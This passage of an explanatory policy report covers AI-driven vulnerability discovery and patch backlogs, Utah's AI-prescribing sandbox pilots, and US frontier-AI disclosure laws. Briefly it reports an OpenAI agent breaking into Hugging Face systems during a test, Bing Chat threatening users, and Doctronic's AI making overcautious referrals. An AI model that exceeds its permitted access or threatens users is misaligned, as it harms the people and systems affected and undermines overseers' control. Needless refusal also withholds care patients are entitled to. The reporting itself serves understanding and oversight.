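| New CVE records (CVE.ICU's count) | 48,150 in all of 2025 | 97,664 by 14 November |
| Flaws in Microsoft's monthly release | about 100, before June 2026 | 1,415 in October |
| Exploited flaws (Google's count) | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 from January to August |
| Share exploited (VulnCheck) | about 1.4% | about 1.4% |

Microsoft's October release is the most striking example. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that it patched 1,415 flaws, of which Microsoft rated 85 critical and attackers had already exploited only one. Patching so many flaws is partly good news, since they had been in the software all along, but customers had to install fourteen times the usual number of corrections.

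The steady share of exploited flaws is somewhat reassuring. Attackers have ignored nearly all of the newly recorded flaws, so a doubling of discoveries has not led to a disproportionate rise in exploitation. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for the time being, helping people find flaws more than it helped them attack.

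However, if the share holds steady while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At a rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of the first 100,000 in 2026. If AI were only finding obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, and attackers had otherwise behaved as before, the share would have fallen by half.

Other counts suggest that the share of published flaws that attackers exploit did fall somewhat. Hinton reports figures from Cisco's research unit Talos, which found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37%. Together these imply that the exploited share fell by about a third. Google's researchers found a larger increase in exploited flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives their figure of 141 in eight months, about two-thirds more per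 month than in 2025. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws that had become public, and not to a flood of flaws unknown to the software's makers.

The counts differ because every catalogue has its own rules. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, lists 674 exploited flaws for eight months of 2026, nearly five times Google's number. It does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which raises the published total even if software is no worse and attackers are no busier. Timing would also distort the ratio, since attackers may not exploit a flaw published in November until the following spring.

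None of these figures measures damage. One exploited flaw in hospital software can matter more than a hundred in programs that few people use, and Slammer spread through a single flaw. The share also doesn't show how many attacks the new patches prevented, which is the benefit defenders hope to get from AI. Judging whether people are safer than a year ago would require data on break-ins and losses.

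### Early access for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could search important software before the public or attackers had a similar model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that the project started with twelve large technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In October Anthropic combined the project with a programme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

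Glasswing restricts access, whereas fuzzers were open to everyone. It is a capability-modifying intervention intended to give defenders a head start in adapting, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access can help in the short run. The head start may be brief. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), estimates that models anyone can download trail the best models by 3 to 12 months. On that estimate, defenders' lead, counted from April 2026, would end between July 2026 and April 2027.

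They have three separate tasks to do in that time: finding flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes. Glasswing's partners fix their own products privately, so outsiders cannot count the results. But Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, reports the flaws it finds to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, and publishes the totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Progress by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
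|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

AI now finds possible flaws faster than people can review them. The outside firms had reviewed only one in six, and Anthropic calls human review the step that limits the pace. Confirmed findings were also waiting to be reported, with only 1,862 sent to maintainers. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports without outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them.

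Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May they had patched only 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to the dashboard text that Openwall (2026) reproduces. But the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch had since tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,450.

### How bad is the backlog?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion. It counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. The 217 are the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, which gives a status for each finding it lists. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the dashboard shows 629 because it counts every fix a maintainer has released, even if the maintainer never replied to the report.

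The larger number is the better measure of repairs, and it has also grown faster. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) records that the dashboard showed 421 patches in September, when the ledger showed 202. Maintainers therefore released about 208 more patches in two months, not 15, but that is still very few compared with 12,000 new findings.

VulnCheck also misreads the jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that others are finding and fixing the same flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, as Anthropic has in its models' reputation.

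Some of VulnCheck's criticism is better founded. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, but this includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. But the developers of curl, a program that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and rejected 19 of them as not being vulnerabilities. They rated the other six as minor. Curl is only one project, and its code is older and better tested than most, so it may not be typical. Still, Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

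A false or exaggerated report takes time that the maintainer could have spent on a real repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down so that they could design patches, according to an account reposted by longform.social. In October the curl project stopped accepting private reports of minor and medium flaws because it was receiving too many from all sources.

For open-source software, the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. Microsoft, which has thousands of paid engineers, released 1,415 corrections in one month, more than twice as many as open-source maintainers had released in response to Anthropic's reports since the programme began. Funding maintainers and sending them a tested patch with each report would probably do more good than building a better model for finding flaws.

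Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code. This is the best reason for optimism about the offence-defence balance, since a large program contains a finite number of flaws and defenders can remove each one permanently. The forecast depends on new code, much of which AI now writes, having fewer flaws than old code.

### Less time to fix and install

Waiting for a patch has become riskier because a flaw that one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone using another. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) therefore cuts the time before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. If attackers can find a flaw themselves, keeping it secret mainly prevents users from protecting themselves. But volunteers who maintain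 software have no more time to fix flaws than before. Anthropic promises to include a patch where it can, and to negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

Users may not install a patch even after it is released. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases the fix, so it does not measure how many people have installed it. Nobody publishes a reliable figure for installation across hospitals, utilities and small agencies, though one would be more useful than another count of flaws.

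A case from November 2026 suggests how little time defenders may have to respond. More than 100 flaws became public that month in OpenEMR, a free medical records system that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. Many were published through VulnCheck, which then set up decoy copies of the system to watch for attackers. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attacks on five of the flaws began within 24 hours; Slammer's victims had six months to install a patch before the worm struck.

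Attacks on decoys do not show how many clinics suffered a break-in, and VulnCheck sells products that warn of such attacks. But a small practice without computer staff could hardly have responded within a day. None of these flaws had appeared in the US government's catalogue when Baines wrote on 4 December, which is another reason to treat counts of exploited flaws as minimums.

So the balance between offence and defence seems to depend on the task. Defenders have the advantage in finding flaws because they can use AI on their own code before anyone else sees it. Large software companies can fix what they find. Once a flaw is public, however, the advantage shifts wherever organisations are slow to install the fix, because attackers can act while defenders schedule maintenance, wait for a manufacturer or keep patients' records available.

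### Help for water systems, hospitals and town halls

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help such organisations. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes subsidised access to its security models, along with training, technical support and partnerships. The programme starts with American water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI intended them to use the whole sum within six months and planned to expand to other countries. A week later it announced a 50% discount on one tier of access for every verified government body.

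Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that such operators have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defences. Subsidised models mainly help with the budget. A water company with one technician may learn about dozens of weaknesses in its pumps' control system and still have to wait for the manufacturer to fix them, or for a quiet night to install the patch. OpenAI recognises this problem and is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies, to train an initial group to check findings and coordinate repairs. This hands-on help seems the most promising part of the plan, but it is also the hardest to expand quickly.

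The commitment consists largely of OpenAI's own products, so it probably costs the company well below $1 billion. OpenAI also had reasons to show that it took security seriously. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that one of the company's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. The help is still useful to a town that could not otherwise afford it. But essential services need maintenance for decades, so they need funding that lasts longer than a six-month subsidy from a supplier.

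### When the defence causes the failure

Automatic updates protect people who would never install a patch, but they can also spread a mistake to every customer at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on customers' Windows computers. The update made the software try to read a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, which crashed the computers. A fault in CrowdStrike's testing program had let the error through.

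CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million computers had crashed, over a hundred times as many as Slammer infected. Many could not start up to download the fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Researchers in San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined, although CrowdStrike disputed their methods. The company said from the start that this was not a cyberattack.

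CrowdStrike had sent the update to everyone simultaneously. It now releases such updates in stages and lets customers choose how early to receive them, so a mistake should show up on a few machines first. But customers who receive an update last are unprotected for longer. A delay of a few hours seems well worth it for most updates, but the OpenEMR attacks suggest that a delay of weeks may not be.

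The number of patches in 2026 has made this trade-off more pressing. When more than a thousand arrive in a month, a customer who tests each patch before installing it will fall behind, while one who installs them all immediately has many more chances to break a working system.

Organisations can prepare for both kinds of failure by making sure they can work without computers for a while. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes how British financial regulators require this of banks. A bank has to identify its important services, set the longest interruption customers could tolerate, and show it can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. The rule applies whether an attacker, a supplier or the bank's own update caused the interruption. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury reinforced these expectations for attacks that use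 AI. Few clinics or water companies could manage the same paperwork, but a simpler fallback can be enough for a few hours, as the emergency dispatchers near Seattle found in 2003 when they switched to pen and paper.

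## Utah's pilot for AI prescriptions: loosening oversight in stages

In Utah's pilot of AI that prescribes medicines, a doctor approves every prescription for the first patients, and the checks become lighter as more people use the service. California similarly lets self-driving cars advance from one permit to the next. After its faulty update in 2024, CrowdStrike also began sending new versions of its software to a few computers first.

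### A temporary exemption in return for data

Utah runs the pilot through a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator temporarily suspends particular rules for one firm, which accepts conditions and supplies data in return. Without the exemption, a company whose software prescribed drugs would break the state's licensing laws. Legislators could have changed those laws for everyone, but they had almost no evidence of how such software performs with real patients.

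The state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the programme, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Firms in any industry can apply with a plan for deployment and safety. Earlier participants included a school app for teenagers' mental health and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions (JD Supra, *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*).

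Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant, signed the first agreement on prescriptions in October 2025 and launched the service in January 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against a doctor for unprofessional conduct merely because the AI's renewals carry that doctor's name. The exemption lasts twelve months and can be extended once, by up to twelve more. The office or the company can end it at any time for any reason.

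However, a state cannot waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, and ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

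### From renewals to new prescriptions

Doctronic's AI can only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or the pill bottle, and the system checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If nothing raises a concern, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances and injections.

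The acne pilot, which Nolla Health began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI starts a treatment. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients with mild to moderate acne pay a $4.99 subscription, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments, and Nolla's clinicians handle anyone who needs another kind of drug. Patients check in weekly, and those who are not improving also move to a clinician. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

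*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review for Nolla, the same number as for Doctronic.

| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: acne |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each prescription in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Doctor checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Weekly |

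Fadul told KSL that Nolla's second stage would cover about 500 patients, bringing the total to about 600. Nolla's shorter stages are defensible because acne is rarely dangerous and a patient can stop using a cream, whereas wrongly continuing a heart drug can be fatal.

Both companies report to the state every month. Doctronic must say how many requests its AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and whether there were any complaints. It must also report harm to patients, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware", so its reports may leave out a patient who is hospitalised three months later and never tells the company.

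### Who is liable

The Doctronic agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue. But in the company's terms of service, state officials found a claim that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

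The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had learned from this by the time it dealt with Nolla. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output, and required it to submit its terms of service before launch. The agreement also provides for outside auditors to check patient data with the names removed.

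Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber even when the AI decides alone, and that the company has accepted that it and its physicians are liable. But the state has agreed not to discipline those physicians for prescriptions the AI issues under their names. An injured patient would therefore depend mainly on the courts, and would have to prove that the AI's mistake caused the injury.

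### What 100 or 500 patients can prove

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of prescriptions, and each patient receives one prescription. The chance of seeing no serious error in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if no serious error appears in *n* patients, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock's calculation for self-driving cars uses the same reasoning.

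| Patients with no serious error | True rate is below | Chance of having missed an error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |

So a service that makes no serious errors with 100 patients could still have a true serious error rate of nearly 3%. At 0.6%, a service with 100,000 patients would make 600 serious errors. These limits assume that no serious errors have been found. If one turns up among 500 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 0.95%.

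These limits also hold only if the reviewing doctor notices every error. If doctors catch only half, the limits double, to 6% after 100 patients and 1.2% after 500. Doctors may check less carefully after a long run of sensible recommendations, and if they rely on information the AI collected, they may not realise that it failed to ask something important.

Even careful reviewers assess only the prescribing decision, so they can miss harm that develops later. Chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure, can disturb the salts in the blood over several weeks, and the policy memorandum proposes that patients on it see a doctor around day 90. If a pilot's first stage ends after a set number of patients rather than a set period of follow-up, it could finish before most of them reach day 90.

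The first patients may also differ from later ones. According to the memorandum, nobody knows how far people who choose an AI service differ from other patients. For acne, skin colour is a concern because Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues found in 2022 that several AI systems for diagnosing skin disease did worse on dark skin. If only ten of Nolla's first 100 patients have dark skin and none of the ten suffers a serious error, the true rate of serious errors for such patients could still be as high as 26%.

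Finally, the software will change. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found some of its referrals overcautious. But the AI would then be approving harder cases that it used to pass to a doctor, and its record on easier cases is a poor guide to how well it would handle them. The Doctronic agreement has no rule that restarts the count after such a change. Waymo's count of driverless miles has the same problem.

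Sampling in the third stage partly solves this. If doctors check 50 renewals a month and the error rate jumps to 5%, they have a 92% chance of seeing at least one error in the first month. They would probably miss an isolated error, which has only a 5 to 10% chance of being in the sample.

The stages are still much better than a single decision to approve or refuse, because they limit how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt. Their main flaw is that the Doctronic agreement lists measures, such as the rate of agreement with doctors, but doesn't set the figure at which the pilot advances or stops. State officials have said only that the AI must show "consistent safety" before the pilot advances. Setting a figure in advance would take little effort and would make it harder for either side to explain away a bad result.

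### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the results the state has published for the renewal pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They judged 31% of the referrals overcautious.

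A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This figure is flattering, because a second opinion on rejected renewals alone can only raise the approval rate. A fair test would also have had the second doctor check some renewals that the first had approved. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, reports a more informative comparison, in which doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

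All the reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, though the state has since begun an independent review. Doctronic's application had cited a study, co-written by the company's founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of 500 consultations. That study covered urgent care, so it was weak evidence about renewals. The pilot's lower figure of 91% shows why it was worth testing the AI on renewals directly.

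About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published scale of medical risk to analyse the cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed, and reported none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office judged that typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of benefits were due in later stages. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage.

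### Doctors' objections and the replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust a dose or notice a new drug interaction. They also complained that they learned of the agreement only after the launch. The board's head, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that officials had in effect said, "no, you don't have a say in it".

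The state refused, replying that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that practising specialists had reviewed the plan beforehand, and that the board's role was advisory. It also suggested that the board members had bypassed the open-meetings law by writing their letter outside an open meeting.

The criticism nevertheless improved the pilot. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the policy memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal. A regulator could have found these risks without pilot data by consulting the boards before the launch. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that board members did help develop the acne pilot.

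In the memorandum, the office also considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. It decided against this, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. It noted that conventional renewals are also often based on little information. Pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber, and doctors often approve requests from a queue with limited review. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and note the reason when they decline.

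This is a reasonable compromise, but one of the arguments for it is weak. The memorandum relies on the claim that the drug list excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. A few pages later, it calls for blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone and blood thinners, all of which were on the list.

The American College of Physicians (2026) objected especially to the later stages. It argued that agreement between the AI and doctors does not by itself show that the AI is safe, because a system can match doctors in most cases and still miss the dangerous ones. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence before any renewal goes out without a doctor's approval. The College may be asking for too much, since some of the relevant evidence can only come from letting the AI act. But a trial could compare the health of patients who use the AI and similar patients who renew in the usual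 way, while doctors keep their veto.

Doctronic's founders reply that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. They cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. They are right to compare AI prescribing with current care, but the estimate overstates what faster renewals could achieve. Co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes people who cannot afford the drug.

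Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, worried that once people have accepted a system, its maker may be able to change it substantially with much less scrutiny than it first received. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes the commentary in which she raised this longer-term concern.

### Sandboxes in Europe and in finance

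The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox for AI, alone or with other states. Officials advise a firm while it develops and tests a system, then write a report that the firm can use to help show that it complies with the Act. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the officials' guidance in good faith is not fined, but it remains liable for damage to others. These sandboxes mainly help firms meet the rules, whereas Utah excuses a firm from a rule partly to find out whether the rule still makes sense. Legislators can learn more from Utah's approach, but it puts patients at greater risk.

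Finance has the longest record with regulatory sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016 and reported a year later that about 90% of firms in the first group that had completed testing were moving towards a wider launch. Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements later found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than comparable firms outside it. Investors may have taken admission as a sign of quality, which is a reason for Utah to state, as it does in both contracts, that it does not endorse participants.

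These findings are about whether firms succeeded. Utah most needs to know whether financial sandboxes protected customers or led to better rules, and there is much less evidence on that. By October 2026, Utah had pilots with at least four companies (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*), and the slides for the licensing board mention about 40 more proposals. Each pilot needs specialists to vet the plan and someone to read the monthly reports, so the office may have more applicants than it can review.

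## Disclosure, incident reporting and audit laws for frontier AI

Utah gets data on AI prescribing because companies must supply it in return for an exemption. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, need no such exemption. To learn what these models can do and what has gone wrong with them, a state must require the information by law or rely on what the companies choose to publish. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring such information. The laws followed a dispute over whether California had enough evidence to regulate frontier AI.

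### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether their models could cause critical harm and put safeguards in place, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that they would have submitted safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill also required developers to have a way to shut their models down, and it provided for incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protection.

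Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. He argued that a small specialised model might be more dangerous than a large one. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted any state law to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress from California had already argued in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Wiener, who wrote the bill, called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

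The two sides had different kinds of evidence in mind. No frontier model had caused mass casualties, so anyone who accepted only observed harm as evidence had none. Supporters pointed to warnings from leading researchers and to risks that the companies themselves acknowledged. Wiener's office also cited a survey in which 73% of AI researchers expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern that AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups. The survey is better evidence of researchers' concern than of the danger itself. The veto blocked the incident reports and audits that would have helped to show whether the concern was justified.

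### Using policy to produce evidence

When he announced the veto, Newsom said that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts would help the state develop guardrails based on a scientific analysis of where frontier models were heading, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) treat observed harm as only one kind of evidence, alongside simulations, comparisons with other industries, and adversarial tests, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. The example shows why a government should not always wait for casualties, but the comparison with AI is imperfect, because physicists have a well-tested theory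 of nuclear explosions and nobody has a comparable theory of what the next AI model will do.

New evidence had also emerged in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a virology test. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's early-warning level for helping with serious cyberattacks. Anthropic, like other companies, added safeguards against weapons development to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger. Google and Anthropic published these findings about their own products, although no American law required them to.

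In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani and 19 other researchers, several of whom had worked on the California report, made the general argument in the journal *Science*. Evidence should inform AI policy, they wrote, and policy should speed up the production of evidence. They recommended that governments:

- encourage developers to test models before release, with help from outsiders who disclose who paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish unfavourable results
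- require major companies to tell the public, and not only officials, more about their safety practices
- monitor harm after release through incident databases, with clear rules about who must report what, and to whom
- protect outside researchers who test models in good faith
- strengthen defences elsewhere, for example among suppliers of biological materials
- help scientists to establish where they agree, as the UN's climate panel does.

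The protection for outside researchers would remove an obstacle to measuring how easily a criminal could misuse a model. Researchers have to get round the model's safeguards to measure this, but the usual terms of service forbid doing so, and they risk losing access or facing legal action.

### Biases in the existing evidence

A few months earlier, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had criticised a 2024 article by many of the same people. That article held that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, and it proposed four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks. Casper and colleagues considered the milestones so vague that nobody could tell when they had been reached. Their deeper objection was that existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will consistently neglect some risks.

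AI companies decide what to disclose. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could not learn from the mistake.

Some effects are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can easily spot a model that makes harmful statements about a group and train it to stop, but the model may still make subtler associations that disadvantage the group. One review found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability.

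Unprecedented harms are the most difficult because no record of them exists. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since by the calculation that applied to Utah's patients, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight. However, people also ignored evidence they already had. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights and advised against the launch.

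Casper and colleagues also worry about who does the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. By one estimate, a large majority of computer science academics have worked for big technology companies or received money from them. AI researchers are richer than most people and come from a narrow range of cultures, so they may overlook harm to people unlike themselves.

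Tobacco and fossil fuel companies funded research and exaggerated scientific doubt to delay regulation, much as Ethyl relied on Kehoe's rule to keep leaded petrol on sale. Casper and colleagues fear that calls for evidence-based AI policy could also delay regulation. They point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and that the article did not disclose them. The writers later added a general note that some of them had unlisted affiliations. Readers had good reason to want this information, but it does not make the argument wrong, and the *Science* article did list such ties. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because cigarette makers denied dangers that their own scientists had found, whereas several AI companies have published test results that make their products look dangerous.

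### Regulating substance and regulating process

The paper's most useful idea is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process rules govern how developers work, much as labeling rules require food companies to print nutrition facts. If scientists understand a risk poorly, that can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they help people understand the risk.

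SB 1047 contained both liability provisions and incident reporting requirements. Someone who doubted the evidence could reasonably have opposed the liability provisions and still wanted the incident reports, but California's governor has to sign or veto such a bill as a whole.

The distinction also answers part of Newsom's objection to thresholds. The cost of training a model is a crude guide to its danger, which matters a great deal if expensive models are banned. If developers only have to register them, a badly drawn threshold mainly creates some unnecessary paperwork, although a small but dangerous model would still escape notice.

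Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for process rules. The table shows how far SB 53, which California passed later that year, meets them.

| Does SB 53 require it? | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Yes | Internal risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; information on security measures; whistleblower protection; incident reporting |
| Partly | Basic information about models; independent risk assessments; access to documents for the public and officials |
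| No | A government AI institute; registration of models; monitoring reports after release; information on computing power; information on shutdown procedures; comparison of companies' documents in court; labels on AI-generated content |

Some of the gaps matter less than others, since a separate Californian law deals with labels and the federal government has an AI institute.

Companies could object that 15 duties are too many. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. Companies could also fear that the information would lead to stricter laws or lawsuits, which it might, but only if it persuaded legislators or judges. The fear of lawsuits is a reason to make documentation compulsory, because lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing.

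By July 2025 the two groups agreed on most of what governments should do next. Both wanted disclosure, incident reports and outside testing, and neither thought governments should wait for harm before demanding information. They differed more on how far governments should compel testing. The *Science* paper recommended that governments encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues wanted governments to be able to require independent assessments.

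They also disagreed about how much to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. The *Science* paper emphasised it, while Casper and colleagues preferred rules that apply whatever the risk, because forecasts of marginal risk are always partly speculative. The remaining dispute, over how much evidence should justify an actual restriction, is the most important, and more reporting will not settle it.

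### What the laws require

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cites the expert report in its preamble and copies one of its principles almost word for word. According to a comparison by the law firm Fisher Phillips, the law is milder than SB 1047. It has no shutdown requirement or fixed testing regime, and it gives developers 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

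New York followed with the RAISE Act, which restores the 72-hour deadline, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The EU regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that most leading developers have signed.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
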